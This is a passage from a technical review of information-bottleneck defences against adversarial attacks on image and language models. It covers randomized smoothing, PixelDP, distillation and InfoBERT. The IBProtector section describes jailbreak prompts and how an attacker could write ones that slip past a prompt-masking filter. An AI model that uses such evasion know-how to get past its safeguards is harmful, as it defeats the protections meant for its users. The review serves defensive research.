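and penalises the differences between the w_i. Hua and colleagues interpret the w_i as causal effects with the influence of style removed. A simpler interpretation is that the penalty makes the output respond evenly to small changes in the features, which could improve robustness whether or not the causal account is right.

With an older architecture, AlexNet, CausalIB kept 35.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under twenty steps of PGD at 8/255, compared with 22.8% for VIB and 0.1% for an undefended network. Both parts of the method contributed. On MNIST under PGD, accuracy was 39.0% with the VIB penalty alone, 16.9% with the new penalty alone and 53.7% with both.

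Hua and colleagues list four signs that these results do not come from gradient obfuscation, but two of them are the same check, that PGD does more damage than FGSM. Plain VIB also passes this check in their tests, so passing it doesn't rule out the problem that the re-test found in VIB. Another check is that attacks do less damage without access to the network than with it. CausalIB kept 36.0% under attacks without access and 35.9% under attacks with access, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. The remaining check, that accuracy falls to chance or below when the perturbation is very large, is more useful, and CausalIB passed it.

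They also used a Carlini and Wagner attack that they describe as adaptive. It was too weak to show much on MNIST, where an undefended network kept 88.9% accuracy. Alemi and colleagues had used a Carlini and Wagner attack to reduce their ordinary MNIST network's accuracy to 0%.

The best evidence for CausalIB is its performance under AutoAttack, which includes a search that doesn't use gradients. On CIFAR-10, it kept 28.7% accuracy with AlexNet and 34.7% with a wide residual network. VIB kept 18.6% and 26.6%, while the undefended networks fell to zero. These figures suggest that a late bottleneck can provide some real resistance, though an attack designed for CausalIB might lower its accuracy further.

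Hua and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training does better on CIFAR-10. In their PGD test, an adversarially trained AlexNet kept 61.2% accuracy, 25 points more than CausalIB. CausalIB had higher clean accuracy, at 91.8% compared with 85.4% for the adversarially trained network.

### Adding adversarial training

Adversarial training addresses the main theoretical weakness of a late bottleneck, because it discourages the layers before the bottleneck from magnifying small changes. The two methods could therefore complement each other, but simply combining them has not worked well.

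Qian and colleagues compared several combinations on CIFAR-10. For some of them, they first trained an ordinary "reference" network on clean images, then trained the new network to reproduce the reference network's last-hidden-layer output for the clean image even when given an attacked version. For VIB, the table shows the variant that estimates the rate with a second network. The attack is forty steps of PGD at ε = 0.03.

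| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 46.4% |
| VIB | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| Adversarial training | 90.2% | 67.1% |
| VIB and adversarial training | 74.6% | 56.3% |
| Adversarial training and reference network | 87.1% | 71.7% |
| VIB, adversarial training and reference network | 89.6% | 75.8% |

Adding VIB to adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 16 points on clean images and 11 under attack. With a reference network, adding VIB raised both accuracies. These results suggest that the training target matters as much as the bottleneck.

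The absolute figures are unreliable. The undefended network kept 46.4% accuracy under the PGD attack, although undefended networks fell to zero in the stronger tests by Korshunova and colleagues and by Hua and colleagues. The attack therefore probably missed many errors, and Qian and colleagues did not use AutoAttack. They also estimated the rate with a lower bound, and minimising a lower bound does not guarantee that the rate itself is low.

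### Distillation from robust teachers

In distillation, a student network learns to imitate a larger teacher network. Information Bottleneck Distillation (IBD) uses an adversarially trained teacher and trains the student on attacked images. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi et al., 2026) adds a second teacher trained only on clean images.

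The method has two versions. In Double Distillation, the student learns its answers for clean images from the clean teacher and its answers for attacked images from the robust teacher, but copies internal features only from the robust one. In Joint Distillation, it copies features from both teachers. Learned weights determine which teacher layers each student layer should match.

The results on CIFAR-10 for a student with 11 million parameters were:

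| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| IBD, one teacher | 83.25% | 51.81% |
| Double Distillation | 84.08% | 51.69% |
| Joint Distillation | 84.02% | 51.89% |

The clean teacher added about 0.8 points of clean accuracy and left robust accuracy almost unchanged. Part of this gain depends on the training settings, because settings that suited IBD better raised its clean accuracy to 83.62% and halved the gap. Student size affected robustness more. Under AutoAttack, IBD's accuracy was 44.3% with a student of 1 million parameters and 53.5% with one of 21 million.

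IBD is also only loosely an information bottleneck. Its compression term is the squared difference between the student's features and the teacher's. Copying features does not limit how many bits they carry, so if the teacher's features are detailed, the student's can be too. Takahashi and colleagues cite research that identifies adversarial training as the source of robustness in such methods, and distillation as an efficient way to transfer that robustness to the student.

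In the AutoAttack results above, adversarial training is well ahead of late bottlenecks used alone. CausalIB kept 34.7% accuracy with a wide residual network, which has 46 million parameters according to Takahashi and colleagues. Their Joint Distillation student kept 51.9% with a quarter as many parameters. That student is small, and robust accuracy rose with size, so adversarial training can score higher. The bottleneck's advantage is clean accuracy, which was 92.7% for CausalIB and 84.0% for the student.

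### Compressing the output to protect a model

A bottleneck at the output can also keep users from extracting what a model has learned. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models that companies sell access to. To predict each next token (a word or part of a word), the model computes logits, the raw scores of every token in its vocabulary. A competitor who can see the logits can distil the model into a cheaper copy.

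The logits contain much more information than the chosen token. Two sentences may both continue with "Paris", for example, but the scores of the other candidates will differ with the context, and a student model can learn from these differences. Fang and colleagues measure the extra information as I(X;Z|Y), where X is the text so far, Y is the correct next token and Z is the vector of logits. CEB penalises the same quantity. If Z contained only the correct token, this quantity would be zero, and distillation would be no better than training on the correct tokens.

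Their method leaves the model unchanged and multiplies its logits by a learned matrix M, so that users receive Z′ = MZ. By the data-processing inequality,

I(X;Z′|Y) ≤ I(X;Z|Y).

The inequality alone does not guarantee any protection, because its two sides are equal if M is invertible. A competitor who learned such an M could undo it. Any useful reduction has to come from how M is trained.

Minimising I(X;Z′|Y) alone would not work either, because a useless constant output makes it zero. Fang and colleagues therefore train M to keep the correct token's score high while changing how the logits would train a stand-in student. They compute the direction in which the original logits would move the student's weights, and train M so that the new logits move them in as different a direction as possible. They use this second objective as a substitute for I(X;Z′), which they consider infeasible to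 estimate directly for language models. Training this way makes the outputs less useful to students that learn like the stand-in, but does not establish a limit in bits.

Fang and colleagues report that, in tests with several language models and four distillation algorithms, the method made distillation significantly less effective while preserving task accuracy. The method gives no comparable protection against adversarial inputs, because M acts only after a manipulated prompt has passed through the whole model. If the prompt has changed the preferred token, a transformation that preserves the model's answers will pass the wrong token to the user.

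## Bottlenecks near the input

The effects of a bottleneck near the input are much easier to calculate, because few or no layers come before it to magnify an attacker's change. For noise added to the pixels, researchers can even prove how large a change the prediction will withstand. However, bottlenecks near the input also make the network less accurate.

### PixelDP and the place for the noise

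*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) bases its robustness guarantee on privacy research. Differential privacy protects the people in a database by adding noise to any published result, so that altering one person's record barely changes the distribution of results. The paper's method, PixelDP, treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records.

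A PixelDP network adds noise at one layer and averages its class scores over many draws. Let s(x) be the average score of a class. For any change from x to x′ of length L or less, the noise ensures that

s(x) ≤ eᵃ s(x′) + b,

where a and b are constants that the designer chooses. Applying this to the winning class and to its rivals shows that the prediction can't change if

top score > e²ᵃ × (runner-up's score) + (1 + eᵃ) b.

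Lecuyer and colleagues used a = 1 and b = 0.05. With these values, if two classes share the whole score, the winning class needs just over 90% of it.

With Gaussian noise, the standard deviation has to be

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/b)) · ΔL/a,

which is about 2.5ΔL at these settings. The sensitivity Δ is the most by which the layers before the noise can magnify a change, and it largely decides where the noise should go. On the pixels themselves, Δ is 1. After one linear layer, it is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is easy to calculate. Deeper in the network, the practical method is to multiply the sensitivities of all the layers so far. The product overstates the true magnification, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most, and an estimate of Δ that is twice too high doubles the noise. Some common components, such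 as batch normalisation, do not fit the calculation at all. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore recommend adding the noise early.

They also describe a way to protect an already trained classifier. For ImageNet, they trained a small autoencoder (a network that reproduces its own input) with noise added after its first layer, and placed it in front of an existing Inception network. The guarantee extends to all later computation for the same reason that the data-processing inequality does, provided no skip connection bypasses the noise.

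When noise is added inside the network rather than to the pixels, training tends to enlarge the activations until the noise has little effect. PixelDP therefore constrains the weights before the noise to keep Δ, the most those layers can amplify a change in the input, at 1 or below. Networks trained without the noise had almost no certified accuracy, which is the share of test images classified correctly with a guarantee that no change up to a stated size will alter the classification.

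The ImageNet network built for L = 0.1 had 68.3% clean accuracy, compared with 77.5% without the defence. Its certified accuracy was 59% for changes smaller than 0.09. Building for L = 1.0 lowered clean accuracy to 37.7%.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a much stronger guarantee for Gaussian noise on the pixels. Their method turns any classifier into a "smoothed" one. It makes many noisy copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. If the top class wins a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up a share p_B, no change shorter than

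R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. With σ = 0.25 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the certified radius R is 0.32. With 99% to 1%, it is 0.58.

The proof asks which classifier would be the worst possible one to have. An attacker who changes the image moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. Among all the classifiers that give the top class a share p_A around the original image, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Even for this classifier, after a change of length d the top class keeps a share of

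Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ).

With two classes, the prediction holds while this is above one half. For a change of length σ, p_A must be above 84%, slightly less than the 89% from the earlier calculation based on the divergence between codes. The argument assumes nothing about the base classifier, and the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. At PixelDP's settings, with the same noise and a 90% score, this argument would certify a radius about 3.3 times as large.

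Unlike late bottlenecks, smoothing limits how much a change in the input can be magnified. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of certified networks, states that a smoothed class score, after conversion by Φ⁻¹, can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance in the input, however erratic the base classifier is.

### What the guarantee costs

A classifier that has never seen noisy images does badly on them, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with noise. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) instead cleaned each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, and passed the result to an ordinary classifier. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier.

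The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at four radii, with the clean accuracy of the same smoothed classifier in brackets. Each paper reports its results at the best noise level for each radius.

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 71.1% (82.8%) | 74% (79%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 64% (79%) |
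| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 29.5% (60.0%) | 40% (68%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 13.1% (60.0%) | 29% (68%) |

The last column comes from Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They noticed that the denoiser misestimates the noise, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. They therefore search for the noise that causes the largest errors in the denoiser and classifier, and train the classifier on the resulting images. They tested only 100 ImageNet images, so a figure of 74% has a standard error of about 4 points. Their lead at a radius of 0.5 could be due to chance, but chance is much less likely to explain their lead at 3.0.

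Smoothing reduces accuracy on clean images even in the best results. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used is 88.6% accurate without smoothing. The smallest noise level in their table lowered that by about 6 points, and the guarantee covers only 71.1% of the images.

These radii are also small. A change of length 1.0, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of an ImageNet image, moves each value by less than one of the 255 steps of brightness. A per-pixel attack with the usual limit of 8/255 can reach a length of about 12. The certified figures therefore can't be compared with the AutoAttack results for late bottlenecks, which come from attacks with that limit on smaller images. PixelDP did worse than adversarial training against per-pixel attacks, and Lecuyer and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are weak against them.

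Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound. The two bounds can be far apart. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) describes this gap as persistent and narrows it with tighter estimates of the vote shares and of the classifier's sensitivity.

Estimating those shares takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the certified radius is only about 4σ, because a finite sample can't establish that the true share is 100%. Predicting a class without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker could push an image towards such a tie.

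Unlucky sampling can also make a certificate wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026), which builds deterministic guarantees into the network instead, gives the usual rate of false certificates as below 0.1% and argues that this is still too high for security-critical uses. Speed has improved more. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation based on a local linear approximation of the network, and reports certification nearly ten times as fast.

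### Noise that does not select

Smoothing is a crude information bottleneck. Whereas a VIB learns which information to obscure with noise, smoothing lowers the rate by adding the same amount of noise to every pixel, whether it shows the animal or the sky behind it.

Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise before their content disappears, because their pixels are more redundant. Where a 56 × 56 image has one pixel, a 224 × 224 version has 16, and averaging those 16 reduces the noise to a quarter. The denoiser exploits the same redundancy, but it can't restore what the noise has destroyed. Carlini and colleagues found that the classifier did better after a single denoising step than after the usual long sequence of small ones. This is because the first step already has all the available information about the image, and each later step adds fresh noise. *Adaptive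 Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found the same on ImageNet, where extra steps lowered clean accuracy.

Two lines of work let the noise depend on the image, as it does in a VIB, but keep smoothing's robustness guarantee. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that the guarantee holds if the noise level is constant throughout the certified region around each image, so different images can have different noise levels.

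*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) lets the defence take several noisy looks at an image, with each look depending on what the earlier ones found. Looks with noise levels σ₁ to σ_k give the same certified radius as a single look with σ, where

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_k².

Two looks at σ = 0.35 let through about as much information as one at σ = 0.25. The network could use the first look to locate the animal and the second to concentrate on it, which would restore some selection and keep the guarantee.

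Noise can also be added partway through the network. *SPLITZ* (Zhong and Tandon, 2024) limits how much the first half of a network can magnify a change in its input, and adds noise before the second half. If the first half magnifies changes by at most K, a certified radius of R at the midpoint becomes R/K at the input. Zhong and Tandon report better results than earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The advice to add noise early therefore depends on how hard it is to bound K, and a later position can work where training keeps K small.

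### Compressing the image

Before smoothing became established, several groups hoped that ordinary lossy compression would remove adversarial changes. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), by Guo and co-authors, tried five transformations:

- cropping and rescaling the image;
- reducing each colour value from 8 bits to 3;
- JPEG compression at quality level 75 out of 100;
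- total variance minimisation, which looks for a smoother image close to the original;
- quilting, which rebuilds the image from small patches of clean images.

The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that quilting and total variance minimisation worked best against four standard attacks when the classifier had also trained on transformed images. Quilting lowered accuracy on clean images, and total variance minimisation slowed the network because it solves an optimisation problem for every image.

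All four attacks rely on gradients, which most of these transformations interfere with. Athalye and colleagues broke the defences with smooth substitutes and averaged gradients, the two methods described in the background section. JPEG compression and reduced bit depth return an image much like the original, so the attacker can treat either transformation as the identity function when computing the gradient. Lecuyer and colleagues list input transformations among the defences that had mostly been broken by the time they wrote, some within months of publication.

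Reducing colour values to 3 bits shows how a defence can discard most of the information in an image and still leave the attacker's influence intact. It cuts the maximum content of a 224 × 224 colour image from 1.2 million bits to about 450,000. The eight remaining levels are about 36 steps of brightness apart. Suppose an attacker raises a value by 8 steps. In about 78% of cases the value stays at the same level and the change disappears. In the other 22% it crosses to the next level and the change becomes 36 steps. The average effect is

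0.22 × 36 ≈ 8 steps,

the same as without the transformation. A classifier that adds up evidence over thousands of pixels will receive almost the same total push.

The gradient is now zero almost everywhere because the output is flat between levels. An attack that follows the gradient stops at once, although the errors remain.

Discarding information protects a prediction only if the classifier treats the codes for the original image and every permitted variant alike. Bit reduction maps many pairs of images to the same code, but an attacker can choose a variant that crosses enough quantization boundaries to change the prediction. Large enough Gaussian noise makes the original hard to distinguish from any permitted variant. The certificate for randomized smoothing, which adds such noise, doesn't depend on gradients, so it also holds against attackers who don't use them.

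Randomised defences also need the right amount of noise. Lecuyer and colleagues attribute the failure of some earlier ones to noise that was too small for the sensitivity of the layers before it. A textbook chapter in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that too much noise destroys the information about the class.

### Discrete visual tokens

Codebooks round more coarsely, because they work on whole patches instead of single colour values. *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness* (2021), by Mao and co-authors, combines each patch's pixels with a discrete token that stands for an entry in a codebook, and feeds the result to a vision transformer. Small differences in texture often leave the token unchanged, so it is more stable than the pixels.

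The paper reports improvements for several transformer architectures on seven benchmarks of ImageNet classification under distribution shift. These benchmarks do not measure robustness to adversarial attacks.

The design is also a leaky bottleneck, because the pixels still enter the network. Tokens alone, with 196 patches and a codebook of 1,024 entries, would limit the input to 1,960 bits. Including the pixels removes that limit, so a lower rate can't explain the improvement. A more likely explanation is that the tokens make stable features such as shape easier to use, and the network relies less on fine texture. Keeping the pixels is useful because two patches that share a token may still differ in a way that affects the label.

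A bottleneck in a learned tokeniser is early relative to the transformer, but may not be early relative to the input. The tokeniser is itself a network with several layers, and an attacker's change can grow as it passes through them.

### Words and prompts

Attacks on text usually replace words with near-synonyms or add words that a reader would ignore. Limiting how much information each word's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the network, carries about the word is the language counterpart of adding noise to pixels. *InfoBERT* (2020) does this when adapting BERT, a language model, to a task. It penalizes the mutual information between each word and its embedding, summed over the words of the text. Words that have the same role in the task can then get more similar embeddings, so that swapping one for the other has less effect on the rest of the network.

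One objection is that a single word lacks the context needed to judge its relevance. In most film reviews, the difference between "two" and "nine" is irrelevant to whether the writer liked the film, but in a review that ends "two out of ten", it determines whether the review is positive. A penalty on individual embeddings has to apply one rule to every occurrence of a word, so it may remove the distinction before later layers can use the rest of the sentence. The four-bit label in the section on position posed the same problem. The reward for predicting a review's label helps preserve the distinction, because blurring "two" and "nine" lowers accuracy on reviews that contain scores, but the effect is weak if such reviews are rare in training.

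IBProtector, the method in *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck* (2024), avoids this objection by reading the whole prompt first. It defends language models against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce what it would normally refuse. A smaller network, the extractor, gives every token in the prompt a probability π of being kept. IBProtector draws a random mask from these probabilities, replaces the masked tokens with filler, and sends the result to the language model.

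Three terms train the extractor. One rewards it if the language model can still predict the preferred response from the masked prompt. Another discourages abrupt changes in π between neighbouring tokens, so that the extractor tends to keep or drop whole phrases. The compression term charges each token

π ln(π/r) + (1 − π) ln((1 − π)/(1 − r)),

where r is a target share of tokens to keep. With r = 0.2, keeping a token for certain costs 1.61 nats and dropping it for certain costs 0.22. A token therefore has to earn its place by making the preferred response easier to predict. Ideally, the extractor removes the strange phrasing that makes a jailbreak work and leaves enough of the request for the model to recognise and refuse it.

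The design shifts the problem to the extractor, which reads the uncompressed prompt. An attacker who knows about the defence can write a prompt that makes the extractor keep the harmful parts. The mask also leaves the tokens it keeps unchanged, so a jailbreak in plain, relevant-looking language may reach the language model almost whole.

### Detail that a later task needs

How much an early bottleneck reduces accuracy depends on how fine the distinctions in the task are. PixelDP allows a rough comparison, because Lecuyer and colleagues used the same architecture on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has photographs of the same size in 100 narrower classes.

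| Dataset | No defence | L = 0.1 | L = 0.3 | L = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.1% | 98.2% | 11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 87.0% | 70.9% | 44.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.6% | 62.4% | 44.3% | 22.1% |

At L = 0.1, the defence lowered clean accuracy by 8.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 16.2 on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100's finer classes are one likely reason for the larger drop, though it also has only a tenth as many training images per class. Accuracy on MNIST, whose digits are large and simple, barely fell until the noise overwhelmed them.

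This matters most when one network serves several tasks. Each task can have its own late bottleneck on top of a shared encoder, but an early bottleneck affects every task. If a designer tunes the early bottleneck to tell vehicles from animals, a later task that involves reading number plates can use only the information that remains. Similarly, a prompt filter trained on everyday conversation may discard a file name or a minus sign that another task needs.

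When a task depends on fine detail, noise is easier to adapt than a learned filter because the operator can reduce it. Carlini and colleagues note that their diffusion model handles any noise level without retraining, so such a task could run with a smaller σ, though the certified radius would also be smaller.

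## Experiments that move the bottleneck

The early and late bottlenecks described so far come from papers that used different networks, datasets and attacks, so we can learn little about position by comparing their results. Other experiments vary the depth of the bottleneck, or the depth of the attack, within one network. Most favour later positions, but in each experiment something else changes along with the depth.

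### Shallow and deep bottlenecks in one network

A phone or a satellite can save bandwidth by sending a compressed code instead of the whole image to a larger network elsewhere. The device has little computing power, so its encoder has to be small, which puts the bottleneck near the input. In *Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication*, Furutanpey, Frangoudis and colleagues (2024) tested whether this position gives less protection than one near the output. They built three versions each of residual networks with 18, 50 and 101 layers.

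One version had no bottleneck. In the shallow version, a small autoencoder replaced the layers before the first main block. Those layers hold about 1% of the network's parameters, and the autoencoder's encoder had roughly 100,000 to 150,000 parameters. The autoencoder learned, without labels, to reproduce the features a trained network computes at that depth. In the deep version, the bottleneck came just before the final classification layer, and the network learned to predict the label from a short code. For both positions, Furutanpey and colleagues looked for the lowest rate that left accuracy almost unchanged. The table converts their rates from bits per pixel to bits per image.

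| Dataset | Average clean accuracy | Shallow bottleneck | Deep bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 581 bits | 32 bits |
| SVHN (digits from house numbers) | 94.0% | 442 bits | 9 bits |
| ImageNet64 (ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels) | 49.4% | 5,190 bits | 47 bits |

On ImageNet64, the shallow code is about 110 times as long as the deep one. Naming one of 1,000 equally common classes takes 10 bits, so the deep code can hold little information beyond the class.

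They then applied four attacks: FGSM, the Carlini and Wagner attack, EAD (a variant of Carlini and Wagner that favours changing few pixels), and JSMA, which makes large changes to the pixels that most influence the prediction. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the 50-layer network lost.

| Attack | ImageNet64: no bottleneck | Shallow | Deep | CIFAR-10: no bottleneck | Shallow | Deep |
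|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 39.7 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 68.6 | 42.9 | 34.1 |
| EAD | 32.6 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 85.1 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 34.1 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 88.9 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| JSMA | 34.5 | 10.1 | 5.5 | 85.1 | 19.6 | 16.1 |

Across all networks, datasets and attacks, the deep version lost less accuracy than the shallow one in 35 of 36 comparisons. The exception was the 101-layer network on SVHN under FGSM, where the deep version lost 42.9 points and the shallow one 40.5. On ImageNet64, the deep version's advantage tended to grow with the number of layers in the network. Under JSMA, it was 1.0 point with 18 layers and 8.6 points with 101.

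Furutanpey and colleagues also conclude that the advantage grows with task difficulty, but whether it does depends on the attack. With the 50-layer network under FGSM, the advantage was 8.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.8 on the much harder ImageNet64.

The researchers had expected the deep bottleneck to do better, for two reasons. A longer encoder has more steps to separate useful information from the rest. And a shallow code that has to serve many possible tasks keeps detail that a given task doesn't need, such as a tree frog's finer markings when the task is only to name the species. An attacker can exploit that detail.

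A bottleneck can also give an attacker a new target. In a separate test on MNIST, Furutanpey and colleagues used an attack that alters an image until its code resembles that of an image of the digit 1. After the attack, the 18-layer network with a deep bottleneck labelled 1,802 of the 10,000 test images as ones, compared with 927 for the ordinary network. The network with the bottleneck was also less accurate, at 52.3% against 61.6%. They did not report this test for the shallow version, so it does not show whether the bottleneck's position affects this weakness.

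### What else changed with the depth

The comparison is useful to an engineer choosing between these two designs, but it does not isolate the effect of position, because the shallow bottleneck was trained to reproduce features and the deep one to predict labels. A shallow bottleneck trained on labels might have discarded the frog's markings too. The two versions also kept very different amounts of information, so the shallow version's larger losses could come from its objective, its rate or its position.

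The pattern across attacks is a further reason for caution. Without a bottleneck, the 50-layer network lost more accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the Carlini and Wagner attack than under FGSM, as one would expect from an attack that searches over many steps. With the deep bottleneck, it lost five times as much accuracy under FGSM as under the Carlini and Wagner attack. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern, in which a one-step attack outperforms an iterative one, as a symptom of gradient obfuscation. Here the symptom is ambiguous because the attacks had different budgets. The Carlini and Wagner attack and EAD made considerably smaller changes overall than FGSM did.

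A thesis by one of the paper's co-authors suggests another explanation. *Evasion Resilience in Variational Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks* (Szabó, 2024) describes what appear to be the same experiments in more detail. Szabó created every adversarial image by attacking a network without a bottleneck, then tested the networks with bottlenecks on the same images, to simulate an attacker who does not know about the bottleneck. The paper is unclear about whether its results come from the same procedure.

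If they do, the figures for the bottlenecks measure only how well an attack on one network transfers to another. This would explain why FGSM did the most damage. The Carlini and Wagner attack moves an image just across the decision boundary of the network under attack, so a slightly different network will often still classify the result correctly. FGSM changes each pixel by the full amount allowed, which was 8/255 for colour images in Szabó's experiments, so more of its effect transfers.

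The same procedure would also favour the deep version for a reason unrelated to robustness. The shallow version keeps almost all the ordinary network's layers and imitates the few it replaces. The deep version trains the whole network with the bottleneck in place, so its weights can end up quite different. An image that fools the ordinary network is more likely to fool a close copy, so the deep version could score better simply because it resembles the attacked network less.

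The small differences in the results also deserve little weight. On CIFAR-10, the 50-layer network without a bottleneck lost 88.9 points under the Carlini and Wagner attack, more than the average clean accuracy of 85.3%. Under EAD, the deep version lost 8.8592 points with 18 layers and 7.8592 with both 50 and 101 layers, so the table may contain copying errors.

### Penalising one block at a time

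In *IB-RAR*, Xu, Perin and Picek (2023) applied the same objective at different positions in a network. They used the HSIC penalty described earlier, which penalizes dependence between a layer's activations and the input and rewards dependence between the activations and the label. Their main network was VGG16, which has five blocks of convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers. They trained a separate network on CIFAR-10 for each position and tested it with ten steps of PGD at 8/255.

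| Layers with the penalty | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 0.10% |
| Any one of blocks 1 to 4 | 89.3–90.5% | 0.01–0.05% |
| Block 5 | 89.6% | 8.25% |
| First fully connected layer | 91.0% | 9.85% |
| Second fully connected layer | 91.0% | 3.27% |
| All layers | 92.0% | 25.61% |
| Block 5 and both fully connected layers | 91.0% | 35.86% |

Penalising a single early block had no effect, and penalising early blocks along with late ones made the result worse. Later placement was not always better, since robust accuracy was three times as high at the first fully connected layer as at the second. On SVHN, block 5 gave the highest robust accuracy, 16.8%, while the two fully connected layers reached 9.0% and 10.0%. Block 4 also gave some protection, at 6.4%.

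The best result, 35.86% accuracy under PGD, requires a mask as well as the penalty. After training with the penalty, Xu and colleagues measure how strongly each channel of the last convolutional layer depends on the label, and the mask switches off the 5% that depend on it least. The penalty alone gave 12.39% accuracy, and the mask alone gave 0.16%. In an 18-layer residual network, the full method reached only 5.37%, so its success with VGG16 may not extend to other architectures.

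The mask stays at the last convolutional layer wherever the penalty goes. Part of the reason for putting it there came from Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), who used a bottleneck as a probe in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*. They froze an adversarially trained VGG16 and learned, for each image, how much noise each channel of that layer could tolerate before the network stopped predicting the correct label. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, keeping only the noise-tolerant channels raised accuracy from 44.7% to 99.4%.

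The procedure uses the correct label to choose the channels, so the choice itself can reveal the label. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 79.7% to 99.9%, which suggests that it did. The 99.4% figure is therefore not evidence that a defence could reach that accuracy. The probe does show that useful information survives in the last convolutional layer during an attack, but a network in use would have to find it without the correct label.

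Xu and colleagues also tested the two parts of the HSIC penalty separately. Penalizing only dependence on the input cut VGG16's clean accuracy to 41.7% and left it with 0.16% accuracy under PGD. The 18-layer residual network scored exactly 10% on both clean and attacked images, as a network that always predicts the same class would. Rewarding only dependence on the label gave VGG16 normal clean accuracy but 0.06% under PGD. The layer-by-layer results therefore describe the best place for compression combined with extra label training, not for compression alone. The same penalty weight may also compress some layers more than others, because HSIC depends on the scale of the activations.

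The robustness is doubtful. Xu and colleagues ran an adaptive attack, using PGD to maximise the method's whole training loss, including the HSIC terms. Ten steps lowered accuracy from 35.86% to 15.38%, but 100 steps lowered it only to 22.64%. A longer attack that keeps its best result should cause at least as many errors as a shorter one, so the attack was not working reliably. The true robust accuracy is at most 15.38% and could be much lower. Xu and colleagues reported no adaptive attack on the networks with a penalty at a single layer, whose accuracy of 8% to 10% might be lower under one.

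The method did better when combined with adversarial training. It raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained VGG16 from 42.0% to 44.6% under 100 steps of ordinary PGD, the most damaging of these attacks for both networks. That experiment did not vary the bottleneck's position.

### Moving a bottleneck up through BERT

The language model BERT turns each word into a vector and then revises the vectors layer by layer to reflect the surrounding words. InfoBERT compresses the word embeddings, near the start of this process. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, argued that the embeddings still lack context, and put a noisy bottleneck between BERT's last layer and the classifier instead.

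The experiments tested the idea on short film reviews (SST-2), news articles classified by topic (AGNEWS) and long film reviews (IMDB). The table shows accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that ranks words by their influence on the prediction and replaces them with similar ones. The attack could change at most 15% of the words. FreeLB is a form of adversarial training that perturbs the word embeddings.

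| Dataset | BERT | InfoBERT | Bottleneck after the last layer | The same with FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 25.3% | 31.5% | 37.6% | 40.4% |
| AGNEWS | 9.1% | 65.0% | 68.6% | 70.8% |
| IMDB | 0.8% | 32.2% | 52.2% | 64.3% |

The late bottleneck also beat InfoBERT under the other three attacks on every dataset, and its clean accuracy stayed within about half a point of ordinary BERT's. The IMDB figures come from 200 examples, so each has a standard error of about 3.5 points, but chance can't explain a lead of 20 points. On SST-2, the order stayed the same when the attacker could change any number of words, though accuracy fell to 9.5% for InfoBERT and 21.1% for the late bottleneck.

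These attacks do not use gradients, so missing gradients cannot explain the results. But the two methods differ in more than the position of the bottleneck. InfoBERT also trains the representation of the whole sentence to share information with selected stable words, and the late-bottleneck method does not. The researchers also used their own implementation of InfoBERT, and its settings may not have been the best.

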